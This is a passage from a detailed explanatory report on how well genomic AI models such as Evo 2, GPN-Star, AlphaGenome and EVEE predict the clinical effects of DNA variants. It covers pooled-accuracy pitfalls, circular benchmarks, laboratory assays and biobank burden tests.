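Lu and colleagues found this kind of inflation when they compared the leading models. One of the researchers, Po-Yu Lin (2025), explains the finding in *學習全基因體定序分析與臨床應用*, a Chinese-language report on a year of research at New York University. The group sorted variants by region, such as introns, exons and 5′ untranslated regions. Within a region, the models were often much less accurate than their developers had reported, and no single model was best in every region.

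Lin uses Evo 2's scores for splice-site variants and variants in 5′ untranslated regions to illustrate the problem. Evo 2 tends to give splice-site variants low likelihoods, whether or not they cause disease, and variants in 5′ untranslated regions high ones. Within each group, the scores of pathogenic and benign variants overlap heavily. But most of the labelled splice-site variants are pathogenic and most of the labelled 5′ variants are benign, so combining the groups makes Evo 2 look much more accurate than it is within each group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data can weaken, disappear or reverse within the individual groups.

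Pooled accuracy is still useful when a laboratory sorts all of a patient's variants into one list. Splice-site variants should rank above most deep intronic ones because splice-site variants are more likely to cause disease. But the laboratory doesn't need a model with billions of parameters for that, since ordinary annotation software already reports where each variant lies. For a variant whose region is known, Lin recommends the model that performs best in that region. Clinicians should choose the model before seeing any scores, because otherwise they might pick whichever one gives the strongest evidence.

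Despite this criticism, the models can be useful within a single type of variant. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics* reports that, for many types, a modern model ranks a random pathogenic variant above a random benign one more than 90% of the time. But a figure pooled across all types can't show which types those are.

A class with few labels has almost no influence on the pooled AUROC, because each pathogenic variant in the test set counts equally. Suppose a test set of 100,000 pathogenic variants included the 123 from promoters and untranslated regions mentioned earlier, and a model scored all 123 below every benign variant. Its AUROC would be only about 0.001 lower than if it had ranked them all perfectly, so a model could fail completely on promoters and still have an AUROC of 0.997.

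### Accuracy region by region

A fairer test gives every region the same proportion of pathogenic variants. Caron and Rausell (2026) did this in *NCBoost v2* by matching each pathogenic variant with ten common variants from the same type of region, so a score based only on region would get an AUROC of 0.5. They tested CADD and their own classifier for single-letter non-coding variants, also called NCBoost v2. Their classifier learns from labelled variants, using measures of conservation and the predictions of SpliceAI, an older splicing model, and is not a DNA foundation model. These are the AUROCs on their independent test set.

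| Region | Pathogenic variants | NCBoost v2 | CADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introns | 156 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Upstream | 177 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 3′ untranslated region | 80 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 5′ untranslated region | 252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Downstream | 9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Intergenic | 13 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| All regions | 687 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Both scores do much better than guessing in every region. But even with region labels matched, NCBoost v2's accuracy varies a good deal across regions, and the figures for downstream and intergenic variants are based on a combined total of only 22 pathogenic variants. The high figure for introns is probably due largely to SpliceAI, because many of the known pathogenic variants in introns disrupt splicing. It is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on variants in enhancers inside introns.

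A model with an AUROC above 0.8 can also produce many false alarms. In 5′ untranslated regions, NCBoost v2 had an AUPRC of 0.34, so its precision averaged about a third, or two harmless variants flagged for each pathogenic one. The test included only ten harmless variants per pathogenic variant.

CADD's AUROC upstream of genes was 0.86 in the newer test, but Tenywa and colleagues got only 0.347. The newer test had many more pathogenic variants, which suggests that the few in ClinVar were unrepresentative. It also used common variants as the harmless group, whereas Tenywa and colleagues used variants that ClinVar lists as benign. The choice of test variants can therefore greatly change how accurate the same score appears.

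New labels are arriving slowly in the regions where they are scarcest. Caron and Rausell also collected 158 pathogenic non-coding variants reported after January 2025. Their counts by region list 123 variants in introns, 36 in untranslated regions (split evenly between the two ends), and only one upstream, one downstream and three between genes.

The regional counts add up to 164, slightly more than the stated total, but either number is small. The upstream region has only one variant, and NCBoost v2 and CADD both got a perfect AUROC of 1.00 there because each scored that variant above its ten harmless matches. Random scoring would do the same one time in eleven.

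Caron and Rausell then simulated diagnosis by inserting each of these new pathogenic variants into the genomes of 100 healthy people. NCBoost v2 typically ranked the inserted variant above 99.93% of the person's other variants, compared with 98.32% for CADD. If the ranking covered four million variants, about 2,800 harmless ones would score higher than the true cause with NCBoost v2, and about 67,000 with CADD. A laboratory could discard most of these because they are common, but it would then depend on how well the score distinguishes the true cause from the rare ones that remain.

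### Which harmless variants?

Common variants are a convenient harmless group because a variant that many healthy people carry is very unlikely to cause a severe childhood disorder, so testers can include it without a clinical label. But a laboratory would discard such a variant before looking at any model's score. *Understanding the heterogeneous performance of variant effect predictors across human protein-coding genes*, a study of missense variants, makes this point. To bring its test closer to clinical use, the study draws its harmless group from all the gnomAD variants not known to be pathogenic, including rare ones, and accepts that a few of them would cause disease.

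The choice of harmless variants matters particularly for GPN-Star. Ye and colleagues found that variants seen only once in gnomAD were heavily over-represented among the model's most extreme scores, compared with variants carried on more than 5% of chromosomes. This is good evidence that GPN-Star measures natural selection. But most variants seen only once cause no disease, so some of the model's success on OMIM and HGMD may come from separating rare variants from common ones. The results don't show how much of that success would remain if the harmless variants were equally rare.

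Caron and Rausell tested NCBoost v2 with rare variants as the harmless group and got consistent results. The advantage from using common variants may therefore be modest, though a result for one classifier doesn't show that the same is true for GPN-Star.

A variant's location can give a model a similar advantage. *Ranking of non-coding pathogenic variants and putative essential regions* (2019) noted that known non-coding pathogenic variants lie close to coding DNA, perhaps because researchers search there first. If the harmless variants come from all over the genome, a score that simply rises near genes will look accurate. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by also reporting results for each type of variant, and GPN-Star was consistently at or near the top.

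### Circular tests

A test is circular when the model was built using the answers, or the information that produced them. In the simplest case, the same variants appear in the training and test data. Evo 2 and GPN-Star avoid this because they are not trained on clinical labels. EVEE's developers had to keep the test variants out of the training data.

Even if the training and test sets contain different variants, a classifier's accuracy can be misleading when the sets share genes. Suppose 95% of the labelled variants in one gene are pathogenic and 95% of those in another are benign. A classifier that recognises the gene can get most of the test variants right without learning what each variant does. EVEE's probe compares the representations of the changed and unchanged sequences, which should remove some of the information about the gene, but perhaps not all of it.

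Caron and Rausell divided the protein-coding genes into ten groups and trained ten models, each without one of the groups. They scored each gene's variants with the model trained without that gene. They also used at most one pathogenic variant per gene in training, so that a few heavily studied genes couldn't dominate the training data.

The labels can also introduce circularity. When laboratories classify a variant, they may count a computational prediction as evidence, and they routinely use the variant's frequency in the population. A new model that uses similar information will then agree with ClinVar partly because some of the labels were based on that kind of information.

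GPN-Star initially performed worse on ClinVar missense variants than AlphaMissense and PrimateAI-3D, which were both trained with population frequencies. When Ye and colleagues adjusted GPN-Star's scores using frequencies from gnomAD, it overtook PrimateAI-3D and came close to AlphaMissense. Frequency is evidence about harm, so the improvement isn't simply an error in the test. But the improvement would be much smaller for a patient's de novo variants, because nearly all of them are too rare for frequency to tell them apart.

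The same concern applies to AVI, the combined score in AlphaGenome Atlas. According to an analysis of the Atlas paper by Switzerland Omics (2026), AVI's developers trained it on population frequency, without clinical labels. They conservatively estimated each variant's frequency in the ancestry group where it is most common, then labelled the variant "impactful" if that estimate was below 0.1% and "neutral" otherwise. They also balanced the two groups by type of mutation, so that AVI couldn't tell them apart just by recognising types that occur often.

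AVI performs strongly on several classes of ClinVar variant. Its developers didn't train it on ClinVar, so this is better evidence than a similar result from a classifier that was trained on it. But Switzerland Omics warns that the test may still be partly circular, because ClinVar's contributors draw on the same population data and conservation scores as AVI. A test that compares pathogenic variants with common ones would favour AVI even more, because it resembles AVI's training task.

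The scarcity of labels may make this worse for enhancers. Geneticists looking for a cause in non-coding DNA often start with positions that evolution has conserved, so the few enhancer variants they have confirmed are probably more conserved than those they have missed. A model that measures conservation could identify nearly all the known cases and still overlook many of the others.

### What the developers' checks can show

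Developers have run several checks that partly address these criticisms. Goodfire says its probe generalises to held-out data and outperforms other tools across variant types and conservation levels. The preprint describes the probe's performance as "robust across conservation levels". Goodfire also reports that the probe's scores generalise to laboratory measurements in four genes.

The results by conservation level help to rule out the possibility that the probe only measures conservation. If it did, it would do little better than guessing among variants at equally conserved positions. The results by type of variant address Lu and colleagues' criticism more directly, because a model can't raise its score by telling splice sites from introns when the test contains only introns.

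Still, a single variant type can be broad enough to have the same pooling problem. Intronic variants next to a splice site are much more often pathogenic than those deep in the intron, so a model could do well on intronic variants based only on their distance to the nearest splice site. A convincing result for deep intronic variants would need a test that excluded variants near splice sites.

Whether a model outperforms other tools also depends on which tools and variants are compared. An unsigned analysis on Goodfire's file-sharing site compared several newly trained probes with older predictors on 9,841 variants in 60 genes. AlphaMissense reached an AUROC of 0.963 and REVEL, another missense predictor, reached 0.949, both higher than any of the new probes. The analysis is weak evidence because its data have since been deleted and the probes were not the released version of EVEE. Still,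 it suggests that a lead on hundreds of thousands of mixed variants may not hold for missense variants in a particular set of genes.

Pearce and colleagues have published a table of 4,252,870 ClinVar variants that lets outsiders check some of these results. It lists each variant's type, its ClinVar classification, the probe's score and the scores from other tools such as AlphaMissense, CADD and SpliceAI. Anyone can use it to calculate an AUROC for each type of variant if they know which variants the probe was trained on and exclude them.

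### Do insertions and deletions count as a new class?

EVEE's AUROC of 0.991 on insertions and deletions looks like evidence that the probe can handle unfamiliar classes, perhaps including enhancer variants.

However, many insertions and deletions damage genes in ways that are already represented in the probe's training data. Cells read coding DNA three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting one or two letters usually changes the rest of the protein and soon produces a premature stop signal. Single-letter changes can also create premature stops, and ClinVar has thousands of labelled examples. Brixi and colleagues found a feature inside Evo 2 that responds preferentially to both kinds of damage. A probe trained on one kind could therefore recognise the other without learning any new biology.

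Pooling is a problem here as well. Because clinical labels are concentrated in coding DNA, most of the pathogenic insertions and deletions in ClinVar probably shift the reading frame, while many of the benign ones lie in introns. Suppose 90% of the pathogenic ones shift the reading frame and only 5% of the benign ones do. A rule that calls every frameshift pathogenic and everything else benign would get an AUROC of 0.925, although it could not distinguish pathogenic insertions in promoters from benign ones.

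Evo 2's test on 3,894 non-coding variants of this kind is more relevant, because the model couldn't score well on it by detecting disruptions to a protein's reading frame. But "non-coding" includes splice sites, and Brixi and colleagues' overall result doesn't separate them from promoters and enhancers.

AVI's genome-wide table leaves out insertions and deletions, but its developers also trained the underlying classifier on those of up to ten letters. They used the same frequency labels, so the results again depend on how well rarity indicates harm.

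A stronger test of whether EVEE can handle an unfamiliar class of variants would exclude an entire class from its training data. Goodfire could, for example, retrain the probe without variants from 5′ untranslated regions, which have enough labels for a meaningful result, and then test how well it distinguishes harmful variants in those regions from equally rare harmless ones. If accuracy stayed high there, and again when Goodfire withheld 3′ untranslated regions or splice sites, it would be more reasonable to expect useful scores in enhancers. If accuracy fell sharply, clinicians would have good reason to disregard EVEE's scores for enhancer variants, however high its overall AUROC on ClinVar.

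## Do laboratory experiments agree with the predictions?

A variant usually reaches ClinVar only after it turns up in somebody's genetic test, but researchers don't have to wait for that to study it. They can make every possible single-letter change in a stretch of DNA, put the changes into cells and measure what each one does. In part of one gene, *BRCA1*, they found 823 changes that stop the gene working, nearly seven times the 123 pathogenic variants mentioned earlier for the promoters and untranslated regions of all genes combined.

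Laboratory experiments could test a model in regions that lack clinical labels, but so far researchers have mostly run them on genes and regulatory elements already known to be important. The models' predictions agree well with the results for genes and much less well for regulatory elements.

### How the assays work

Saturation genome editing changes a gene in its normal place in the chromosome. Findlay and colleagues did this for *BRCA1* in 2018, using human cells that have one copy of the gene and need it to survive. They cut the gene and supplied repair templates that each contained one changed letter, so different cells ended up with different variants. Over the following days, cells with a damaging variant died out while the others multiplied. The researchers sequenced the cells early and late, and scored each variant by the base-2 logarithm of its late frequency divided by its early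 frequency. A variant that falls from 8 in 10,000 copies to 1 in 10,000 scores −3. The edited gene keeps its introns, so the experiment also detects variants that disrupt splicing.

Deep mutational scanning tests changes to a protein. Researchers build thousands of copies of a gene, each altered to swap one amino acid in the protein, and put them into cells. They then select cells based on a function of the protein, such as helping the cell grow or binding to another molecule, and sequence the copies before and after selection. Most of these experiments use gene copies without introns, so a variant that harms patients by disrupting splicing can look harmless.

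Massively parallel reporter assays measure the activity of regulatory DNA. Researchers synthesise thousands of short pieces of a promoter or enhancer, each with one change, and attach each piece to a reporter gene with its own barcode. Inside a cell, a more active piece leads to more RNA carrying its barcode. Suppose the reference piece yields 400 RNA copies from 100 DNA copies, and a variant yields 220 from 110. Their activities are 4 and 2 RNA copies per DNA copy, so the variant halves the activity.

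These experiments remove some of the shortcuts that inflate accuracy on clinical databases. As *varCADD* points out, saturation reporter assays test variants whether or not they occur in the population, so a model gains nothing by telling rare variants from common ones. A model also can't do well by recognising promoters if every variant in the test lies in the same promoter. However, according to *varCADD*, the assays cover few places in the genome.

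### Evo 2 on *BRCA1*

Brixi and colleagues used Findlay and colleagues' measurements to test Evo 2. They compared the 823 changes that caused loss of function with the other 3,070, which left the gene working normally or had an intermediate effect. They found that Evo 2's likelihood scores performed strongly on coding variants, though the model had not been trained on these measurements. On non-coding variants, and on both kinds together, Evo 2 did better than every other model they tested.

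NVIDIA's software tutorial *Zero-shot prediction of BRCA1 variant effects with Evo 2* gives an AUROC of 0.87 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.74 for the 1-billion-parameter version. At 0.87, an average of about 400 of the 3,070 less harmful variants score as more damaging than a randomly chosen loss-of-function variant. This accuracy is useful for ranking variants, but a patient deciding whether to have preventive surgery needs much stronger evidence.

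The tutorial also warns that some combinations of model, graphics processor and numerical precision give nearly random results. The software still returns a score for every variant, so a laboratory might not notice. Running the model on *BRCA1* first, where the answers are known, would reveal the fault.

The non-coding variants in this experiment lie close to exons, and many of the damaging ones disrupt splicing. Evo 2's success on them is therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts the effects of variants in enhancers. Brixi and colleagues also tested Evo 2 on SpliceVarDB, a database of variants tested experimentally for effects on splicing. Evo 2 had the best zero-shot results on both the 1,181 exonic and the 3,769 intronic variants, but the models they list for comparison don't include SpliceAI or Pangolin, which are designed for splicing.

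Training a classifier on Evo 2's embeddings improved the *BRCA1* results. On the 779 variants held back for testing, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 overall and 0.94 on coding variants. But Brixi and colleagues had used these same variants to choose a layer of Evo 2 and to choose how much DNA to average the embeddings over. They tried ten window sizes, from 16 to 8,192 letters, and 128 gave the best result. They had a separate validation set that they could have used for both choices.

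The resulting bias is probably small. In a test of this size, an AUROC near 0.95 typically varies by about 0.01 by chance, so choosing the best of many similar settings may have raised the reported AUROC by 0.01 or 0.02.

A more serious limitation is that the classifier learned from about 2,500 measured variants in *BRCA1* itself. Most genes have no such measurements, and the best layer and window for *BRCA1* may not be best for another gene. The comparison with AlphaMissense is also uneven, because AlphaMissense is a general model that nobody tuned to this experiment. The AUROC of 0.95 shows how well Evo 2's embeddings can work with thousands of labels, which are not available for enhancer variants.

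Results from a second gene support the zero-shot result. Brixi and colleagues used measurements of 6,837 variants in *BRCA2*, of which 1,156 were damaging, and Evo 2 again beat GPN-MSA and other specialised models on coding and non-coding variants combined. The combined score may partly reflect differences between coding and non-coding variants, as pooled results on ClinVar do. Still, Evo 2 had no *BRCA2* labels to learn from, so this result is better evidence than the trained classifier's of how the model would perform on a new gene.

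Goodfire reports that its EVEE probe agrees with laboratory measurements in four genes: *BRCA1*, *BRCA2*, *TP53* and *LDLR*. This makes it less likely that the probe has only learned the habits of the people who classify variants. But these are four of the most heavily studied genes in medicine, and ClinVar has many labelled variants in each. Laboratories may also have used some of the same experiments to classify those variants, in which case the probe learned part of the answer indirectly. A new editing experiment on a gene with no ClinVar labels would be a harder test.

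### Scans of whole proteins

Ye and colleagues tested GPN-Star on 31 deep mutational scans of human proteins. For each scan, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the measurements. This correlation compares how the two rank the variants, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no consistent relationship. The vertebrate version of GPN-Star outperformed all the other genome-wide models but did slightly worse than models designed for proteins. AlphaMissense and PrimateAI-3D were among the best.

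GPN-Star learned only from aligned genomes, so its results support the idea that evolutionary constraint reflects real effects on proteins, including the effects of changes that no patient is known to have. The results also suggest that a laboratory with a missense variant should start with a protein model. GPN-Star is more useful for variants that protein models can't score, but a protein scan can't test its predictions for those variants.

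Brixi and colleagues ran similar tests on RNA molecules that don't encode proteins, and Evo 2's likelihoods matched the measured effects of mutations better than any competing model's. The result is relevant to genes such as *RNU4-2*, although success on a few well-studied RNAs doesn't guarantee success on others.

Brixi and colleagues also used an experiment in which researchers had disrupted thousands of long non-coding RNAs in five human cell lines to find out which ones the cells need. They scrambled 100-letter stretches of the same genes on a computer and measured how far the likelihood Evo 2 assigned to the sequence fell. These drops helped to distinguish 46 genes that were essential in every cell line from 5,417 that were essential in none, and did so much better than Nucleotide Transformer, another DNA language model. Scrambling 100 letters does far more damage than changing one,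 so a model could identify an essential RNA gene this way and still misjudge most of the single-letter variants in it.

### Reporter assays of promoters and enhancers

CAGI5, a 2018 prediction contest, provides a widely used test of predictions for regulatory DNA. The contest covered 17,500 single-letter variants in 14 regulatory regions, according to *Meta-analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function*. Contestants could train on a quarter of the measurements and had to predict the rest.

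Avsec and colleagues later tested AlphaGenome on these data. Its predictions of DNA accessibility in the cell type that matched each experiment had an average correlation of 0.57 with the measured effects. Two earlier models, ChromBPNet and Borzoi, did about equally well. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.32, so within a typical region the predictions account for roughly a third of the variation in the measurements. Some of the remaining variation is experimental noise, which no model could predict.

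The correlation rose to 0.63 when Avsec and colleagues fitted a regression that combined accessibility predictions from all cell types, and to 0.65 when they added predictions of RNA and of proteins bound to the DNA. Fitting a regression requires measured variants, so 0.57 is the better estimate for an enhancer that nobody has assayed. Even 0.57 may be optimistic for an arbitrary enhancer, because Kircher and colleagues (2019), in *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*, chose elements with known regulatory activity and a known link to disease. A patient's variant often lies in DNA where both are uncertain.

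Predicting which variants have any effect is also difficult. In *GraphyloVar*, Lim and Blanchette (2026) collected 13 sets of reporter-assay results, eight of them from enhancers and promoters. Their own model, which uses aligned mammalian genomes and a species tree, did best on all 13 after they trained it further on assay results from the other sets in the same group. On the eight enhancer and promoter sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.615 to 0.708. Even at 0.708, the model ranks a variant with no detected effect above one with an effect about three times in ten.

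GPN-Star, GPN-MSA and CADD all did worse than this, without the extra training. Lim and Blanchette didn't test Evo 2, because it needs newer graphics processors than theirs, and they didn't test AlphaGenome. They found that their model was less accurate where the alignment had many gaps. This is a reason to be cautious about any alignment-based score in recently evolved regulatory DNA, where few other species have a matching sequence.

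The two tests measure different things, which may explain why GPN-Star performs poorly here but well on disease-causing promoter and enhancer variants in OMIM. Many of the reporter-assay sets came from studies of common conditions such as schizophrenia, depression and lupus, in which a typical variant has a small effect. Natural selection may barely act on a variant that changes a gene's activity slightly, so a model of constraint could miss it and still detect a variant that causes severe childhood disease. Weak selection is a poorer explanation when AlphaGenome misses such a variant, because AlphaGenome is designed to predict molecular effects.

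Reporter assays can also measure splicing. Researchers put an exon and the DNA around it into a small artificial gene and check whether cells still include the exon in the RNA. On one large set of rare variants, Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome had an AUPRC of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for Pangolin and 0.49 for SpliceAI. A laboratory that suspects a splicing error therefore has little reason to stop using the specialised tools it already has.

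Other experiments leave an enhancer in its chromosome, switch it off and measure which genes become less active. Without training on such experiments, AlphaGenome linked enhancers to their genes about as well as a model trained to do so, although it is weak on enhancers very far from their genes. As with the scrambled RNA genes, this is an easier task than predicting what one changed letter will do, but knowing an enhancer's target can help a geneticist decide which gene to examine.

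The published version of the Evo 2 paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), adds laboratory tests of DNA that the model designed. Evo 2 generated sequences intended to have specific patterns of chromatin accessibility, and the tests confirmed those patterns. Other predictive models guided the design by selecting among Evo 2's outputs, so much of the success is due to them. The result doesn't validate Evo 2's likelihood score for a variant in a patient's enhancer.

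### Two edits in a blood-group gene

*AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* describes a direct test of AlphaGenome's predictions. The researchers scored single-letter changes and deletions across *RHD*, the gene for the Rh D blood group, and the 10,000 letters on either side. They looked for rare changes that nobody had studied in detail and that AlphaGenome predicted would reduce the gene's activity. They then tested two, which lie twelve letters apart near the start of the gene. AlphaGenome predicted a large reduction for one and a modest one for the other.

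The researchers edited K562 cells with a base editor, which converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. They then measured *RHD* RNA and the amount of Rh D protein on the cell surface. The variant with the stronger predicted effect clearly reduced both, and the other had a smaller effect. The sites are so close together that AlphaGenome couldn't have told them apart just by recognising a promoter. But with only two variants, a random guess would get the order right half the time.

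The editor also changed nearby letters at the stronger site. AlphaGenome predicted that these changes would reduce *RHD* activity too, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from the intended variant. The paper's results section describes a marked reduction in RNA at the weaker site, but its discussion says that edits at lower-impact sites had no meaningful effect.

The conditions also favoured the model. AlphaGenome's training data included measurements from K562 cells, and both variants were close to the start of the gene, where such models tend to work best. The researchers tested no variant that AlphaGenome predicted to be neutral, so they couldn't estimate how often it gives false positives. In a stronger study, researchers would edit dozens of variants with high, medium and negligible scores, including some in distant enhancers, and measure their effects without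 knowing the predictions.

### Insertions and deletions in promoters

The CAGI5 regions have thousands of measurements for single-letter changes, but a patient may have an insertion or deletion, which GPN-Star's published scores and AVI's genome-wide table don't cover. *A Genomic Language Model for Zero-Shot Prediction of Promoter Indel Effects* (Shearer, Orenbuch and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOL-EVE, a model built for such variants and trained on 13.6 million promoter sequences from mammals. Like Evo 2, it predicts a sequence one piece at a time, so it can compare a promoter with and without a deletion.

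Because few labelled examples were available, Shearer and colleagues created three tests for LOL-EVE. They checked whether it scores insertions and deletions as more damaging when they are extremely rare, whether it can identify those that probably alter gene activity in people, and whether it responds to the loss of sites where regulatory proteins bind. They report that it outperformed other models on all three.

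These tests are reasonable substitutes for clinical labels, but each has a weakness. Most extremely rare variants are harmless, and many binding sites can disappear without affecting a gene. The test on gene activity is closer to what a clinician wants to know, but it relies on statistical associations in people, which can point to a neighbouring variant instead of the true cause. Reporter assays can measure small insertions and deletions as well as single-letter changes, so researchers could use them to test LOL-EVE's predictions directly. Until they do so across many promoters, a high LOL-EVE score is best treated as a reason to run such an experiment.

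### From an assay to a disease

*What Do Neighbors Tell About You* notes that a regulatory variant normally affects gene activity in only a few cell types or under particular conditions. Suppose a child has a variant in an enhancer that is active only in the developing limb, and a laboratory tests it in liver cells. The assay will probably show no effect. If the laboratory also chooses AlphaGenome's liver predictions, they will probably show no effect either, so the assay and the model would agree even though both missed the variant's effect in the child's limb.

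Reporter assays also test DNA outside its normal surroundings. The test piece is usually a few hundred letters long and sits close to the reporter gene, whereas a real enhancer may be a million letters from its target. The piece also lacks most of its neighbouring DNA and may not be packaged as usual. Kircher and colleagues accept that these assays are "limited in their naturalness", but value them for measuring variants' effects precisely. A variant may matter in the short piece but not in the chromosome, for instance because a second enhancer compensates for the loss. The reverse can also happen.

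An assay can detect an effect that is too small to cause disease. If a variant reduces a promoter's activity by 20% and the person's other copy of the gene is normal, total output falls by only 10%. Many people probably have differences of that size without any illness. Even saturation genome editing, which tests variants in their normal place in the genome, measures only whether cells survive for some days in a dish. For *BRCA1*, this is a good guide to whether the protein works, but it doesn't measure a woman's risk of developing breast cancer by age 70. An assay designed to detect loss of function can also miss a variant that makes a protein too active.

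A model's scores can correlate with an assay, and the assay with a disease, without the scores correlating with the disease. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.57 with the assay, and the assay has a correlation of 0.6 with how ill people are. If the scores are related to illness only through what the assay measures, their correlation with illness is 0.57 × 0.6, or about 0.34. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from about −0.3 to nearly 1. The scores might reflect the part of the assay that has nothing to do with disease, or something important that the assay misses, and only data on people can show which.

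An experiment on a patient's own variant, in cells where the gene is normally active, is much more informative about that patient than a model's average agreement with assays of other variants. Clinical classification rules therefore treat functional evidence separately from computational predictions. If such an experiment shows that an enhancer variant nearly silences a gene, and losing one copy of that gene is already known to cause the patient's condition, the case for a diagnosis is strong. If nobody knows what losing the gene does to people, the same result confirms the model's prediction but does not establish a diagnosis.

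## Do people who carry high-scoring variants get the disease?

The most direct check on a score is to find people who carry the variant and see whether they are ill. Biobanks make this possible by linking many volunteers' DNA to their health records. Two of the largest are UK Biobank, with about half a million British adults, and All of Us, a US government programme. In these data, scores for protein-altering variants correlate with disease risk in some genes, and DNA models help researchers find groups of non-coding variants that affect people's traits. But rare enhancer variants seldom have enough carriers for researchers to check each variant's score individually.

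### A test without clinical labels

People join biobanks whether or not they or their relatives have a particular disease, unlike most people whose variants are in ClinVar. The hospital staff who record a heart attack and the technicians who measure cholesterol don't know the scores of the patient's variants.

Tabet, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits*, used this independence to compare 24 predictors of missense variant effects. They took 140 gene-trait pairs from earlier UK Biobank studies and measured how well each predictor's scores matched the traits of people with rare variants in those genes. AlphaMissense came first or tied for first in 132 pairs. In All of Us, which had matching data for 116 of the pairs, AlphaMissense and REVEL each came first or tied for first in 110. The 24 predictors ranked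 in a similar order in both biobanks, so the result probably doesn't depend on something specific to British health records.

The count of 132 slightly overstates AlphaMissense's performance, because a "tie" includes any pair in which another predictor did better by a margin that could be due to chance. The earlier studies had also used some of the older predictors, but not AlphaMissense, to find the genes, which could favour those older predictors.

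### Adding up rare variants

A rare variant may have only three or four carriers among half a million people, so researchers analyze rare variants in groups. In a burden test, they give each participant a total based on the rare variants that person carries in a chosen gene, then check whether people with higher totals are more likely to have the disease. The simplest total is a count of these variants. A weighted burden test adds up their scores instead, so a variant that a model scores as damaging contributes more.

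Suppose 300 people carry a rare variant in some gene, and a fifth of the population has high cholesterol. If carrying such a variant had no effect, about 60 of the carriers would have high cholesterol, but 90 do. Chance would produce an excess that large about once in 40,000 tests, which is unconvincing when researchers test all 20,000 or so protein-coding genes.

Now suppose a model gives high scores to the variants of 150 carriers and low scores to those of the other 150. In the high-scoring group, 60 people have high cholesterol, compared with 30 in the low-scoring group. The low-scoring group has the same rate of high cholesterol as the general population. The high-scoring group has twice as many cases as expected, which would happen by chance about once in 60 million tests. Excluding the low-scoring variants, which diluted the gene's effect, makes that effect detectable. Even so, 90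 of the 150 people with high-scoring variants have normal cholesterol, and about 30 of the 60 with high cholesterol would have had it without the variant.

### GPN-MSA and 45 other predictors

*Assessment of ability of a DNA language model to predict pathogenicity* (Curtis, 2025) reports weighted burden tests with GPN-MSA (the predecessor of GPN-Star) and 45 other predictors on the exomes (roughly, the protein-coding DNA) of 469,818 UK Biobank participants. Curtis chose 18 pairs, each a gene and a condition that earlier analyses had linked. The conditions were high blood pressure (167,127 cases), high levels of cholesterol or other fats in the blood, known as hyperlipidaemia (106,091 cases), and type 2 diabetes (33,629 cases).

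For each gene, Curtis added up the scores of a person's rare variants, giving more weight to the rarest, and tested whether the total was related to the condition. The analysis adjusted for sex, ancestry, and separate totals for variants that disable the gene and variants that alter its protein. This makes the test demanding, because a predictor's scores must help show how much a protein change matters, not just that a variant causes one.

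Curtis reports the result as a signed log p-value, or SLP. An SLP of 3 means chance would produce a relationship this strong about once in 1,000 tests, and an SLP of 6 means once in a million. The SLP is negative if people with higher scores have less of the condition than expected. GPN-MSA had a mean SLP of 2.05 and was not the best predictor for any of the 18 genes. CADD's mean was 0.76. The table compares GPN-MSA with AlphaMissense and two much older predictors, on average and for three of the genes.

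| Predictor | Mean of 18 genes | *LDLR* (hyperlipidaemia) | *GCK* (diabetes) | *DBH* (blood pressure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 7.48 | 80.06 | 4.36 | 1.84 |
| PolyPhen-2 (HVAR version) | 5.16 | 50.16 | 10.21 | 3.91 |
| SIFT4G | 4.40 | 36.24 | 11.14 | 5.59 |
| GPN-MSA | 2.05 | 16.91 | 4.38 | 4.11 |

One gene, *LDLR*, accounts for much of AlphaMissense's lead. Without it, the means fall to about 3.2 for AlphaMissense and 1.2 for GPN-MSA. An SLP measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the risk, so a gene with many carriers can have a high SLP even if its variants do little harm.

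Curtis advises clinicians and researchers to use other predictors for coding variants and to consider GPN-MSA for non-coding ones. The advice on coding variants follows from the results, but the advice on non-coding variants is a reasonable guess, since exomes contain too little non-coding DNA to test it. Curtis also notes that these conditions are common and the ranking might differ for rare inherited diseases.

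GPN-Star has done better in UK Biobank, though on the easier question of whether its scores add anything to those researchers already use. Ye and colleagues added all three versions of GPN-Star to DeepRVAT, a neural network that combines many kinds of information about rare variants into a total for each gene. They analysed 34 measured traits in the exomes of 161,822 unrelated people of European ancestry. On average, DeepRVAT found 383 genes without GPN-Star and 402 with it. This 5% gain is notable because DeepRVAT already used AlphaMissense.

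Larger studies had also found 338 of the original associations and 353 of those found with GPN-Star, which is 88% in both cases, so the extra discoveries don't seem to be less reliable than the rest. But the larger studies also used UK Biobank, so many of the same people were probably in both analyses. For comparison, *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* describes a gain of 10.2% in associations with blood traits from a new statistical method for combining existing annotations. The traits and starting points differ, but a gain of 5% is within the range that better statistics can achieve without a new DNA model.

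### Breast cancer and uncertain variants

In *Phenotypic evaluation of deep learning models for classifying germline variant pathogenicity*, Chow, Nathanson and Parikh (2024) used UK Biobank data to test whether scores from the best models then available were related to breast cancer risk. The scores were related to risk for missense variants in *BRCA1*, *BRCA2* and *PALB2*, but not for those in *ATM* and *CHEK2*.

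Poor prediction may not fully explain the models' failure in *ATM* and *CHEK2*. Damaging variants in these genes raise the risk of breast cancer only moderately (Mukhtar, Wilcox and colleagues, 2024, *Protein-truncating and rare missense variants in ATM and CHEK2*). Even with a perfect predictor, a study would need many more carriers to show a difference in these genes than in *BRCA1*.

Chow and colleagues found that the models had "limited clinical utility" when tested only on variants of uncertain significance. According to a summary of the preprint by the science outlet CBIRT, uncertain variants that the models called pathogenic often carried no higher cancer risk than those they called benign, except in *PALB2*. A model can do well on all the variants in a gene and still fail on the uncertain ones, because laboratories have already classified many of the clearest cases, often using the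 same kinds of evidence as the models. The remaining variants are those for which that evidence is weak or contradictory.

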